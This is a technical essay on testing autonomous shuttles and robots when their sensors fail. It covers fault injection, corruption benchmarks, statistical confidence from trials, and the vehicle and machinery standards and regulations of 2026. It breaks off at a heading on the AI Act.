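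In *Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe Super Odometry, a system that weights each sensor separately for each direction to avoid abrupt switches. When they covered one side of the lidar with cardboard, its weight in that direction fell to 60% and the camera's rose to 40%. With the lidar completely covered, its weight was 10% and the camera's was 90%. The system disables a sensor whose weight stays below 10% for two to four seconds. Over the 10-minute test, the largest error was 18 centimetres.

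The team trained a neural network to estimate movement from inertial data alone, for use in smoke too thick for either camera or lidar to work. The network learns a robot's typical motion while the other sensors work. Adapting it to a different vehicle took 45 seconds of driving in clear air. The vehicle then drove repeated figures of eight in and out of smoke without losing track of its position. The inertial network is still much less accurate than a working lidar. In separate tests on new data, its average error was about 1.5 metres for a legged robot and 6.2 metres for a car.

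In the longest trial, a legged robot walked 2,966 metres through dark stairways, glass corridors and smoke, and its final position estimate was off by 20 centimetres. Errors along the way may have been larger, since this figure covers only the end point. Zhao and colleagues say that performance depends heavily on accurate calibration and timing, so a fault like Ingenuity's wrong time stamps could still disrupt the system.

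All these systems estimate the robot's position but do not detect what is in front of it. Wheel sensors and an inertial unit can guide the shuttle along its lane in thick smoke, but they cannot detect a pedestrian. A good position estimate lets the shuttle pull over accurately, but it must still drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect people.

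## Testing with deliberately failed sensors

If each shuttle's lidar fails once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 100 shuttles, each driving 4,000 hours a year, takes seven and a half years to produce 300 lidar failures. Few of them would happen at night with a pedestrian ahead. Engineers therefore cause failures deliberately and observe how the system responds, a method called fault injection. They usually start with recorded data, then move on to simulation, the vehicle's own computer and finally a test track.

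### One lidar failure in four tests

To test the loss of the lidar at night, engineers first delete the lidar data from night-time recordings and run the detector again. This takes about seven minutes for the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes, at the 71 milliseconds per frame reported earlier for BEVFusion on a desktop graphics card. The test is also exactly repeatable, so engineers can change one setting at a time. roboticlab.eu recommends doing the same with the settings of the software that prepares the data, because a different threshold for removing ground points can shorten the range at which a lidar detects a stopped vehicle by tens of metres.

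A recording does not change in response to the planner's output. If the shuttle had slowed down after losing its lidar, every later frame would look different. A test on recorded data can show that the camera first detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, but not whether the shuttle would stop in time.

Simulation can show this, because virtual sensors feed data to the shuttle's real software and the planner's commands move a virtual shuttle. Engineers can make a pedestrian step out at the worst moment without endangering anyone. But simulated sensor data is too clean. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) lists flaws of real lidars that simulations often omit, such as range noise, missing returns and echoes that arrive by several paths. It warns that algorithms tested only on clean simulated data can fail on a real sensor.

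To measure the difference, roboticlab.eu recommends recording some real runs, rebuilding them in the simulator and comparing when the software first detects each object. Suppose the shuttle first detects a dummy pedestrian at 18 metres in real fog but at 24 metres in the simulated copy. The shuttle needs 16.8 metres to stop, so the simulator gives a margin of 7.2 metres when the real margin is 1.2 metres. Until engineers improve the simulator, they should subtract at least 6 metres from the detection ranges it gives for similar fog.

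Next, engineers run the final software on the shuttle's own computer, with live sensors attached and the chip at its normal operating temperature, and unplug the lidar. This lets them measure the detection delay under a realistic load and find out whether the fusion model receives nothing, zeros or a repeat of the last scan when a cable breaks. But sensors on a workbench mostly record the laboratory, so engineers learn little about fog or dirt at this stage.

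On a test track, engineers drive the shuttle towards a dummy, then cover a lens, blow dust at the lidar or disconnect a cable. Only this stage combines real optics, brakes, vibration and electrical noise. It would have revealed the fault in the drone whose radar became unreliable when the motors started. However, track tests are slow and hard to repeat, and engineers cannot schedule natural fog. A fog chamber gives them more control but limits the distance. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes measurements from a chamber 30 metres long, which is enough to test detection at the shuttle's stopping distance but not at its normal range of 40 metres.

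### How the corruption benchmarks create failures

Most published results come from recorded data. The practice of damaging such data artificially began with ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs for testing image classifiers, which *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls a seminal work. Three groups later applied the idea to driving data. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the Stabilizer, designed 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. *RoboBEV* (2023) covers eight corruptions of camera images, and *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers eight of lidar data.

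All three groups named one of their datasets "nuScenes-C", so readers can't interpret a nuScenes-C score without knowing which dataset it comes from. The scores for fog, snow and strong sunlight given earlier appear to come from the dataset with 27 corruptions, since the other two have no sunlight test.

RoboBEV, described in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), simulates camera loss in two ways. "Camera Crash" removes the same two, four or five of the six cameras throughout a scene, while "Frame Lost" removes each camera's image independently in every frame, with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. On average the two remove the same number of images, yet all 22 detectors in the paper's table scored lower with Frame Lost. A test therefore has to specify the pattern of a loss as well as its size.

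Robo3D simulates fog using the physics of the laser pulse. It weakens each echo by the factor exp(−2αR), the same law as in the first section, where α represents the density of the fog and R is the distance. It then calculates the strongest echo from the fog itself. If that echo is stronger than the one from the object, the software replaces the object's point with a false point in the fog. Robo3D also imitates dark cars that reflect too little laser light by deleting some of the points on vehicles. It keeps those vehicles in the list of correct answers, so a detector that misses them scores lower.

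Real fog affects cameras and lidar together. Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, therefore apply matching fog and snow to both. Their benchmark has ten corruptions at three levels, including these five:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (visibility) | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| Lidar beams left, out of 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
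| Probability of a missing camera image | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Probability of a frozen frame | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Physical units make these levels more useful for planning, because the shuttle's operator can compare level 3's visibility of 50 metres with a weather report. The operator can also estimate the loss of signal. A common rule puts α at about 3 divided by the visibility, or 0.06 per metre at level 3. A pedestrian at the shuttle's stopping distance of 16.8 metres then returns exp(−2 × 0.06 × 16.8) = 13% of the normal echo power. RoboBEV's fog levels use values for "thickness" and "smoothness" in an image-editing program, which don't correspond to any stated visibility.

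### What the robustness scores measure

RoboBEV and Robo3D score a model in two ways. For corruption i at level l, with S for the model's score between 0 and 1, the resilience rate and the corruption error are

$$RR_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}S_{i,l}}{3\,S_{\text{clean}}},\qquad CE_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-S_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-S^{\text{base}}_{i,l})}$$

The resilience rate is the retained performance averaged over the three levels. MultiCorrupt's "resistance ability" is the same calculation. The corruption error compares the model's shortfall with a chosen baseline model's, so lower is better. Researchers then average each measure over all the corruptions.

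The resilience rate and the corruption error can lead to different conclusions, because the resilience rate measures only the share of its clean score that a model retains. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the camera-only detector Sparse4D retained 55% of its clean NDS of 0.544, while the baseline, DETR3D, retained 71% of 0.422. Both ended up with an NDS of about 0.30, so their corruption errors are about the same. Sparse4D's larger drop matters mainly if the planner still relies on its detections as much as before.

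Averages also depend on which corruptions they include. Essl and colleagues used only five of MultiCorrupt's ten corruptions, leaving out missing camera images, so their average resistance of 76.8% cannot be compared with averages over all ten. Averaging over severity levels can also hide weak results. In the same tests, ordinary BEVFusion retained an average of 67% of its NDS when the lidar lost beams, but only 43% with four beams left.

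Benchmark designers also have a reason to avoid the worst failures, because a test on which every model scores zero can't rank them. Xie and colleagues found that no fusion model worked at all without lidar data, so their "LiDAR failure" test keeps all the points within 45° of straight ahead. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it preserves the data the shuttle needs to detect a pedestrian in its path, so the result can't be used to predict what would happen if a lidar cable broke.

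### Combined failures, and gaps in a stream

Newer benchmarks extend the range of tests. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) applies graded image and lidar corruptions to vision-language driving models. *FogDrive* (2026) has about 660 simulated scenes with camera, lidar and radar data, half by day and half by night. It pairs every clear view with three fog densities, so researchers can compare a model trained on fog with one that first removes the fog from its images. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) addresses corruption of camera data, lidar data or both.

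*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether losing one stream completely is worse than having gaps in every stream, a distinction that driving benchmarks often blur. It covers six fusion models and nine sets of medical and body-sensor data, such as heart recordings and brain signals during sleep. One test removed whole streams at random, and the other cut blocks out of each stream. Both tests removed either 20% or 50%.

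Losing whole streams lowered scores more than losing part of each stream on seven of the nine datasets. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the sleep data, the model FuseMoE scored 0.932 with complete data, 0.887 with half of each stream removed and 0.797 with half of the streams missing.

They also tried filling in missing heart signals with a generative model. This raised every classifier's average score by up to 0.038 when the signals had gaps, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole signals were missing. The generative model processed each signal separately, so it had no data to work from when a whole signal was missing. A model that could use the other signals might have done better.

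The shuttle's safety depends on how the missing lidar data is spread over time. If the lidar misses every fifth rotation for an hour, the shuttle travels an extra 40 centimetres before each delayed scan. If the lidar is instead dead for 12 minutes of that hour, the same share of the data is missing, but at night the shuttle is unsafe at full speed for all 12 minutes.

MuteBench can't show how large the effect would be with cameras and lidar. Its models were also trained on the same kinds of missing data used in the test. In a smaller check, Zheng and colleagues removed data only during testing, and two of the three models did slightly worse with gaps than with missing streams. That check used one of the two datasets that were exceptions in the main test, so it does not overturn the main result.

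*PAMF* (2026) also uses body sensors and combines the two problems. It drops each group of signals with 20% probability and removes 20% of the remaining data in blocks, leaving about 64% of the data. Like MuteBench and the frame-drop test by Li and colleagues, it makes each loss independent, so it does not test common-cause failures. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own benchmark.

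### Whether artificial damage resembles the real thing

Researchers simulate damage because real examples are scarce. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* that real examples are expensive to collect, and Kumar and colleagues found too few severe cases of fog, rain or dirt in nuScenes for a controlled study. Recordings of bad weather also tend to come from different streets and days than recordings of clear weather, so a lower score may be partly due to the streets. With simulation, researchers can test the same street with and without the damage.

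Simulated sensor failures don't fully reproduce real ones. Kumar and colleagues, for example, imitated the effect of fog and rain on lidar by deleting points at random across the whole scene. But fog weakens distant echoes far more than near ones. With α at 0.06, 55% of the echo power remains at 5 metres but only 3% at 30 metres. Random deletion thins out a nearby wall as much as a distant pedestrian, so it probably understates the loss of range. Better fog models exist, but *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* notes that there is no established standard for lidar. One of the models it reviews was designed to reproduce the measurements from the 30-metre chamber, so its results at longer distances are extrapolated.

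Xie and colleagues compared artificial with real damage in two ways. They first checked how often each pixel value occurred in the two kinds of image and found similar patterns. This is weak evidence that the artificial damage is realistic, because in their own results artificial motion blur barely changed the pixel values but sharply reduced detection, while extra brightness changed the values a great deal and did little harm.

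Their second test was more informative. If artificial damage resembles real damage, training on it should help a model cope with real darkness and rain. They trained FCOS3D, a camera-only detector, on daytime images with and without artificial corruptions, then tested it on real night-time images. They repeated the experiment with dry and rainy scenes.

| Real test images (NDS) | Ordinary training | With artificial corruptions |
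|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.387 | 0.388 |
| Night | 0.085 | 0.125 |
| Dry | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Rain | 0.320 | 0.330 |

Training on artificially damaged images raised the night score by 46%, which Xie and colleagues take as validation of their images, but it closed only 0.039 of the 0.301 gap between day and night, or 13%. In rain, it closed 15% of the gap. The artificial images evidently share something with real darkness and rain, but they miss most of what makes those conditions hard. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the scenes. The experiment covers one model and no lidar, and it does not test whether the model that does best on artificial fog also does best in real fog, which a buyer would want to know.

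An engineer can check this directly for the shuttle. With the vehicle parked, the engineer records a dummy at 17 metres through a clean lens and again through a muddy one. Software then adds artificial mud of the same shape to the clean images. If the detector finds the dummy in 90% of the artificial images but only 70% of the real ones, the artificial test overstates detection by 20 percentage points for that kind of mud.

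### Training on the test

A model can also score well because its developers trained it on the same artificial corruptions used in the test. *RoboFusion* (2024) notes that the benchmark with 27 corruptions alters only the validation data. However, developers could use the same public software to corrupt the training images.

When Xie and colleagues deliberately trained DETR3D on the benchmark's failures, its average resilience rate rose from 71% to 85%, and its NDS in artificial snow doubled from 0.191 to 0.383. Its score with crashed cameras hardly changed, from 0.286 to 0.296. They advise against such training for anyone who uses the benchmark to assess a model, since it "defeats the purpose". Training on realistic failures is still good engineering, as the results for modality dropout show, but the model must then be tested on failures that were not in its training data.

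Developers can hold back whole families of corruption from training, for example by training on fog and darkness and testing on dirt and snow. Holding back only the highest level of a corruption used in training is less demanding, but still useful. Maestro, a MuteBench model, was trained with up to 40% of its inputs missing. On data from wearable sensors, its AUROC fell by 0.025 with 20% of the streams missing and by 0.092 with 50% missing.

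Public benchmarks also lose value with age, because developers tend to keep the designs that score well on them. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still reports results on the 27 corruptions from 2023. It also includes a table that compares several kinds of training noise across several test corruptions, so readers can separate the results on damage seen in training from those on new damage.

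### Choosing among thousands of combinations

Take the shuttle's six cameras, its lidar and its forward radar. Each can be lost, frozen, late, misaligned, partly blocked or noisy. (Plausible but wrong data needs a specially built scene, so it belongs in a separate list.) Eight sensors with six failure types give 8 × 6 = 48 single failures. The number of cases in which two different sensors fail is

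$$\binom{8}{2}\times 6^2 = 28\times 36 = 1{,}008$$

With three levels of severity for each failure, the number of pairs grows to 9,072. Timing also matters, since a lidar failure that is harmless on an empty road can be dangerous 17 metres from a pedestrian. If each failure in a pair can begin at any of four moments, there are 145,152 cases. At ten minutes each, running them all on one test track would take almost three years of testing day and night.

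Software testers often save time by covering many pairs in one test. For the shuttle, 48 carefully chosen tests can cover all 1,008 pairs, but seven of the eight sensors fail in each test. The shuttle would brake every time, so engineers would learn almost nothing about individual pairs.

Ranking by hazard works better. For a pedestrian straight ahead, the sensors that matter are the forward camera, the lidar and the forward radar. These three account for 18 single failures and 108 pairs, about a tenth of the full list. Shared causes should come first because, under the earlier assumptions, they produce far more double failures than coincidence does.

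A shared cause can disable more than two sensors, so engineers should test it as a whole event rather than as a pair of failures. For the shuttle, the shared causes might include a voltage dip, a clock jump, a bent roof rack, fog, low sun, mud and an overloaded computer. Testing these seven events and the 18 single failures at three levels of severity requires 75 tests on the real vehicle. Engineers can test the 108 pairs only in simulation unless one gives a surprising result.

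The ranking may be wrong. For example, a faulty rear camera can delay the forward images by flooding a shared data link, even though it seems irrelevant to detecting a pedestrian ahead. Recorded data offers a quick way to check for effects inside the fusion model. Running all 1,008 pairs through the nuScenes validation frames would take about five days on one graphics card. Testing data-link faults requires the real computer. The site roboticlab.eu recommends a similar workflow, in which a fast, simple simulation covers many cases and ranks them by their estimated effect on safety, and a detailed simulation replays the most informative ones. Software can also search automatically for the conditions most likely to break a stated rule, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians.

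### What 300 successful trials can support

Let p be the probability that the shuttle responds wrongly to an injected failure. If the trials are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 1% with 95% confidence, a system with p at 1% must have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}=298.1$$

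So 299 trials without a failure are enough to support the 1% limit. As a rule of thumb, n failure-free trials support a failure rate below about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% would need about 3,000. If one trial fails, the total needed for the 1% limit rises to 473. Even a shuttle whose true failure rate is 0.5%, well within the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

A 1% limit applies only after a sensor has failed, so wrong responses to failures can still be rare. If the lidar fails once in 10,000 hours and the shuttle responds wrongly in 1% of those cases, it makes one wrong response in a million hours.

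The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If 300 trials are divided evenly among the 75 tests, each test is run four times. A shuttle that fails one of those tests 30% of the time still has a 24% chance of passing all four runs. Those failures add only 0.4 percentage points to the average failure rate across all the tests, so the overall claim could be true even if the shuttle is dangerous in one condition.

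Correlated trials support even less. Suppose engineers carry out the 300 trials on ten foggy evenings, 30 on each. Trials on the same evening share the fog, the road surface and the dummy's clothes. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{300}{1+29\times 0.2}\approx 44$$

where m is the number of trials per evening and ρ is the correlation between them, here assumed to be 0.2. Forty-four clean trials support a failure rate below only about 7%. If the trials on each evening were perfectly correlated, there would be ten independent results and the limit would be 26%.

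The same problem affects the large numbers in benchmark papers. RoboBEV's camera dataset contains 866,736 images, made by applying eight corruptions at three levels to 6,019 frames from each of six cameras. Those frames come from 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, and corrupting them adds no new streets or pedestrians. Even if the scenes were all independent and a detector made no dangerous error in any of them, the results would support only the claim that its failure rate per scene is below 2%.

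Repeating a test after a repair raises a similar problem. If trial 212 reveals a fault and engineers adjust the software until all 300 trials succeed, the result no longer supports the 1% limit, because they have fitted the software to those trials. They need 299 new trials with different streets, weather and dummies.

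## What current standards and laws require

Most of the main standards and laws for automated machines require manufacturers to set their own criteria, explain why these are strict enough and keep evidence of having met them. None prescribes a fixed number of fault-injection trials, whether 299 or any other. Some contain other numbers, but these rarely concern how well a machine perceives its surroundings after a sensor has failed.

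Standards from bodies such as ISO, IEC and UL are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Laws bind whoever they name, usually the company that puts a product on the market. The shuttle's manufacturer needs both, because the laws mostly set broad duties and authorities often accept following a standard as a good way to fulfil them.

### Four standards for road vehicles

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, engineers assign each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest). For the higher levels, the current (2018) edition gives targets for random hardware faults.

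| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of single faults that are harmless or caught in time | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Share of hidden faults that are harmless or discovered | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Dangerous hardware failures per hour, below | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the shuttle's designers rate a night-time collision with a pedestrian as ASIL D. The lidar fails once in 10,000 hours, and no other sensor can do its job in the dark. If the lidar were the only hardware involved, a monitor that caught 99% of its failures in time would meet the first target. The remaining 1% would still come to 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a hundred times the ASIL D limit. The monitor would have to catch 99.99% of failures, or the shuttle would need a second sensor that works at night.

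Engineers also have to work out how long a fault can last before it causes harm if nothing responds to it. ISO 26262 calls this the fault tolerant time interval, and detection and response together must take less time than that. The standard requires a time limit for each hazard but leaves its length to the engineers. If the lidar fails with 40 metres of clear road ahead, the shuttle would travel that distance in 5 seconds at full speed. With one second for detection, 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond and 3.2 seconds of braking, it stops after 4.4 seconds, within that limit.

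ISO 26262 deals with computing limits more directly than most of the other documents. It requires developers to estimate upper limits for the software's running time, memory use and communication, and to show that one program cannot interfere with a more critical one. For the shuttle, the relevant figure is therefore the worst case of 235 milliseconds rather than the average of 80.

These hardware figures do not include a camera blinded by low sun, because that falls under ISO 21448, published in 2022. The standard treats the sun as a triggering condition and the camera's inability to cope with it as a performance insufficiency. A computer that is too slow for a crowded street could arguably count as a performance insufficiency too. The manufacturer has to search for triggering conditions, decide what rate of harm is acceptable, and set a target for the evidence. If it accepts one dangerous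 miss caused by glare in 100,000 hours, it needs about 300,000 hours without one, based on the rule of thumb from the previous section. A fleet of 100 shuttles would need nine months to drive that long. The standard does not set the acceptable rate, so a competitor could choose a laxer one.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for handling the errors of learned models. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before it has agreed on a full standard. Developers have to turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as the share of pedestrians it must detect at 17 metres in glare. They also have to show that the training and test data suit the purpose. The specification also covers moving the model from the training computer to the vehicle's computer, a step in which quantisation can change the model's output. It sets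 no minimum score for any of these requirements.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is organised around the safety case, the manufacturer's argument that its product is safe. The standard lists topics that the manufacturer must address or justify leaving out, including failed and degraded sensors, redundancy and timing. An independent assessor then checks the argument, but UL 4600 sets no minimum level of performance for perception.

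The washing pump from the earlier example shows how the four standards fit together. ISO 26262 covers the pump's broken motor, ISO 21448 covers the mud that then builds up on the lidar, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers a fusion model that misreads the half-blocked scan. A UL 4600 safety case has to cover all three together. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, which corresponds to ISO/TS 5083, also combines guidance on design, testing and monitoring after launch in one document. It exempts systems already in use or under development when it was published.

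### The UN regulations of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted them as two texts with similar content but different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China.

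In late 2026, Regulation 185 does not yet bind any manufacturer, and the earliest it can enter into force is about 30 January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object, and otherwise enters into force when the period ends. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

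The responsible committee established the global regulation in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation binds governments rather than companies. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process to bring all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

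GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles as covered by Regulation 185, so the shuttle would need to comply in any country that applies it. The regulation does not cover Tesla's FSD as long as a driver has to supervise it. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers this kind of driver assistance.

Both new texts require a safety management system, tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. Japan's representative told the World Forum that the texts rely on these processes more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*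 (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft contained no single "bright-line" performance metric.

### How the UN texts treat failed sensors

Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of Regulation 185 deals with "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats these words as interchangeable. It applies them to any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain, including warnings from other vehicle systems and problems that a human driver would notice without a warning. On the shuttle, a low-brake-pressure signal, a flat tyre and a failed lidar would all qualify.

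This reading is broader than ISO 26262's definition of a fault. A camera with mud on its lens would count if the mud left the shuttle unable to drive safely on its normal route, even though nothing had broken. Dense fog is outside the shuttle's domain, so in fog the shuttle must recognise that it has left the domain and respond.

The manufacturer also has to describe how the system responds to failures. GlobalAutoRegs lists fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of automated functions among the possible responses. The shuttle's table of speed limits for each combination of working sensors would be a natural part of this description. An authority could check the reasoning behind the limit of 4.5 metres per second on camera alone, but the published summaries and guidance papers give no required detection delay or minimum detection range to compare it with.

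A European Commission proposal from April 2026 encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose for testing the fallback response and why they ran that number of tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the proposal also dropped earlier references to statistical methods for judging sample size. This allows sensible differences between tests of a shuttle and a motorway lorry, but it also leaves the authority to judge whether the trials were independent.

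If the system cannot continue, it has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a deceleration of 4 m/s² beside this fallback in an annex, one of the few numbers in the papers. The figure describes how hard a vehicle brakes and does not cover how early it detects an obstacle.

The UN texts are less definite about where a vehicle may stop. In a proposal on the reporting rules, the engineering body SAE pointed out that the regulation doesn't define "unsafe stop location". A company therefore doesn't have to report a vehicle that reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If a car stopped just past a bend on a fast road, for example, the company might not have to report it unless a collision or another reportable event followed. In September 2026 the United Kingdom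 listed the definition of the mitigated risk condition and the assessment of its risks among the open questions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Monitoring, computing power and a number from an older rule

Once vehicles are in service, manufacturers have to monitor them and report certain events. The clearest reference to computing power is in a proposed explanation of this duty, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). It lists a loss of redundancy, hardware failures and "degradation in computational capability" among the failures to report if they compromise the driving task. If the shuttle's chip overheated and its average frame time rose from 80 to 150 milliseconds, the operator might have to report it. The papers set no deadline for processing a frame, so the manufacturer decides the time limit.

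Recorded data could help an investigator reconstruct a detection delay. The May 2026 amendments to the global text specify that images be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the shuttle's camera went white three seconds before a crash and the monitor reacted one second before it, the images and the log together should show the two-second delay. The images would not show when the camera failed if it did so ten seconds before the crash.

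An older UN rule shows what a measured requirement can look like. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on certain roads. Where the system's top speed is 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. With a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car at that speed needs

$$16.7\times 0.5+\frac{16.7^2}{2\times 4}\approx 43\ \text{metres}$$

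to stop, so 46 metres is a reasonable minimum for a stationary obstacle. The system also needs a strategy for recognising and compensating for conditions that shorten the range, for example by slowing down.

A single range would not work for every vehicle under Regulation 185, because 46 metres is more than the shuttle needs and far too little for a lorry at 90 km/h. The regulation could still use a formula instead of the old 46-metre figure, since stopping distance can be calculated for each vehicle. Without a formula, two authorities could judge the same shuttle differently without either clearly breaking the regulation.

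Another British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The official guidance should help, but it cannot add new duties. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a version dated 13 November for discussion that month, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for about two months before the guidance is final. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework.

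### Road law in the EU, China and the United States

In the European Union, manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles must comply with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The regulation requires the vehicle to detect faults that affect its driving and respond to them, if necessary by moving to a minimal risk condition.

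The regulation also suggests, though only as an indication, that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation could serve as an acceptance criterion. For 100 shuttles driving 4,000 hours a year each, that is one death in 25 years. The figure covers every cause, so the manufacturer has to decide how much of it to allot to sensor failures. At night the shuttle loses its only adequate sensor with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Even if the manufacturer allotted the whole figure to these losses, no more than one in a thousand could end in a death. This gives the engineers a target for their monitor and fallback, which most of the other documents do not provide.

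China has turned its rules into a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for vehicles that can drive themselves under defined conditions. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the UN said the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

If the person who should take over driving fails to do so, the vehicle has to be able to change lanes and should aim for a safe stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. To comply, the vehicle must still be able to sense enough to change lanes after a failure. If its camera and lidar share one power supply, the loss of that supply could make this impossible.

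The United States has no comparable federal approval for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act against defects afterwards, as in its investigation of Tesla. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, validation and safety monitoring after deployment.

### Robots and machinery

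Makers of industrial safety sensors have long had to deal with dirt and failed components. IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification, extends this practice to sensors and sensor combinations that protect people in less controlled places, including outdoors. The manufacturer must state what the sensor can detect and under which environmental conditions. The specification also allows a sensor to send confidence information with its measurement, which the machine can use to determine whether the measurement is reliable enough to act on. For example, a lidar in rain could report lower confidence rather than just returning fewer points.

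IEC TS 62998 defines performance classes from A to F and relates them to the reliability levels used elsewhere in machinery. For example, performance level d in ISO 13849-1 allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The specification therefore supports measurable claims about a sensor, but the detection figures depend on the application. It has no score for a neural network that has lost one of its inputs.

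ISO 10218, the two-part standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It sets reliability requirements for individual safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. It would cover the depot's arm that plugs in the charging cable. If the arm lost its wrist camera, a separate safety function would still have to keep its speed and force within limits. The learned policy could miss the socket without endangering anyone, so ISO 10218 does not need to set a success rate for it.

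ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks and comes closer to testing perception. Engineers place cylinders in the truck's path, including one 200 millimetres in diameter and 600 millimetres long that represents a person lying down. The truck must detect them and stop in time. Many such trucks use a certified safety laser scanner that monitors its own window for dirt. When the dirt becomes too thick, the scanner switches off its "clear" signal and the truck stops.

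A measured detection test and a defined response to a dirty sensor are almost exactly what the shuttle lacks. This combination works for a warehouse truck because the truck can usually stop where it is, and its scanner needs to cover only the next few metres. ISO has also begun work on ISO 25785-1 for robots that balance actively, such as two-legged ones, because they may fall on someone if a safety system cuts their power.

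The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces a directive from 2006, will make some of these duties legally binding for manufacturers, importers and distributors from 20 January 2027. Control systems must withstand the expected stresses and outside influences, and a fault in their hardware or software must not create a hazard. The regulation has specific duties for autonomous mobile machines and for systems that keep learning. An independent body must also assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning.

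The regulation sets no limit on running time, so an overloaded or overheated computer would fall under the general duty to withstand stresses. The regulation also sets no required detection score. Manufacturers usually show compliance through harmonised standards, so the figures in documents such as ISO 3691-4 can acquire legal weight. The shuttle is a road vehicle, so the vehicle rules apply to it instead.

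### The AI Act and general AI standards

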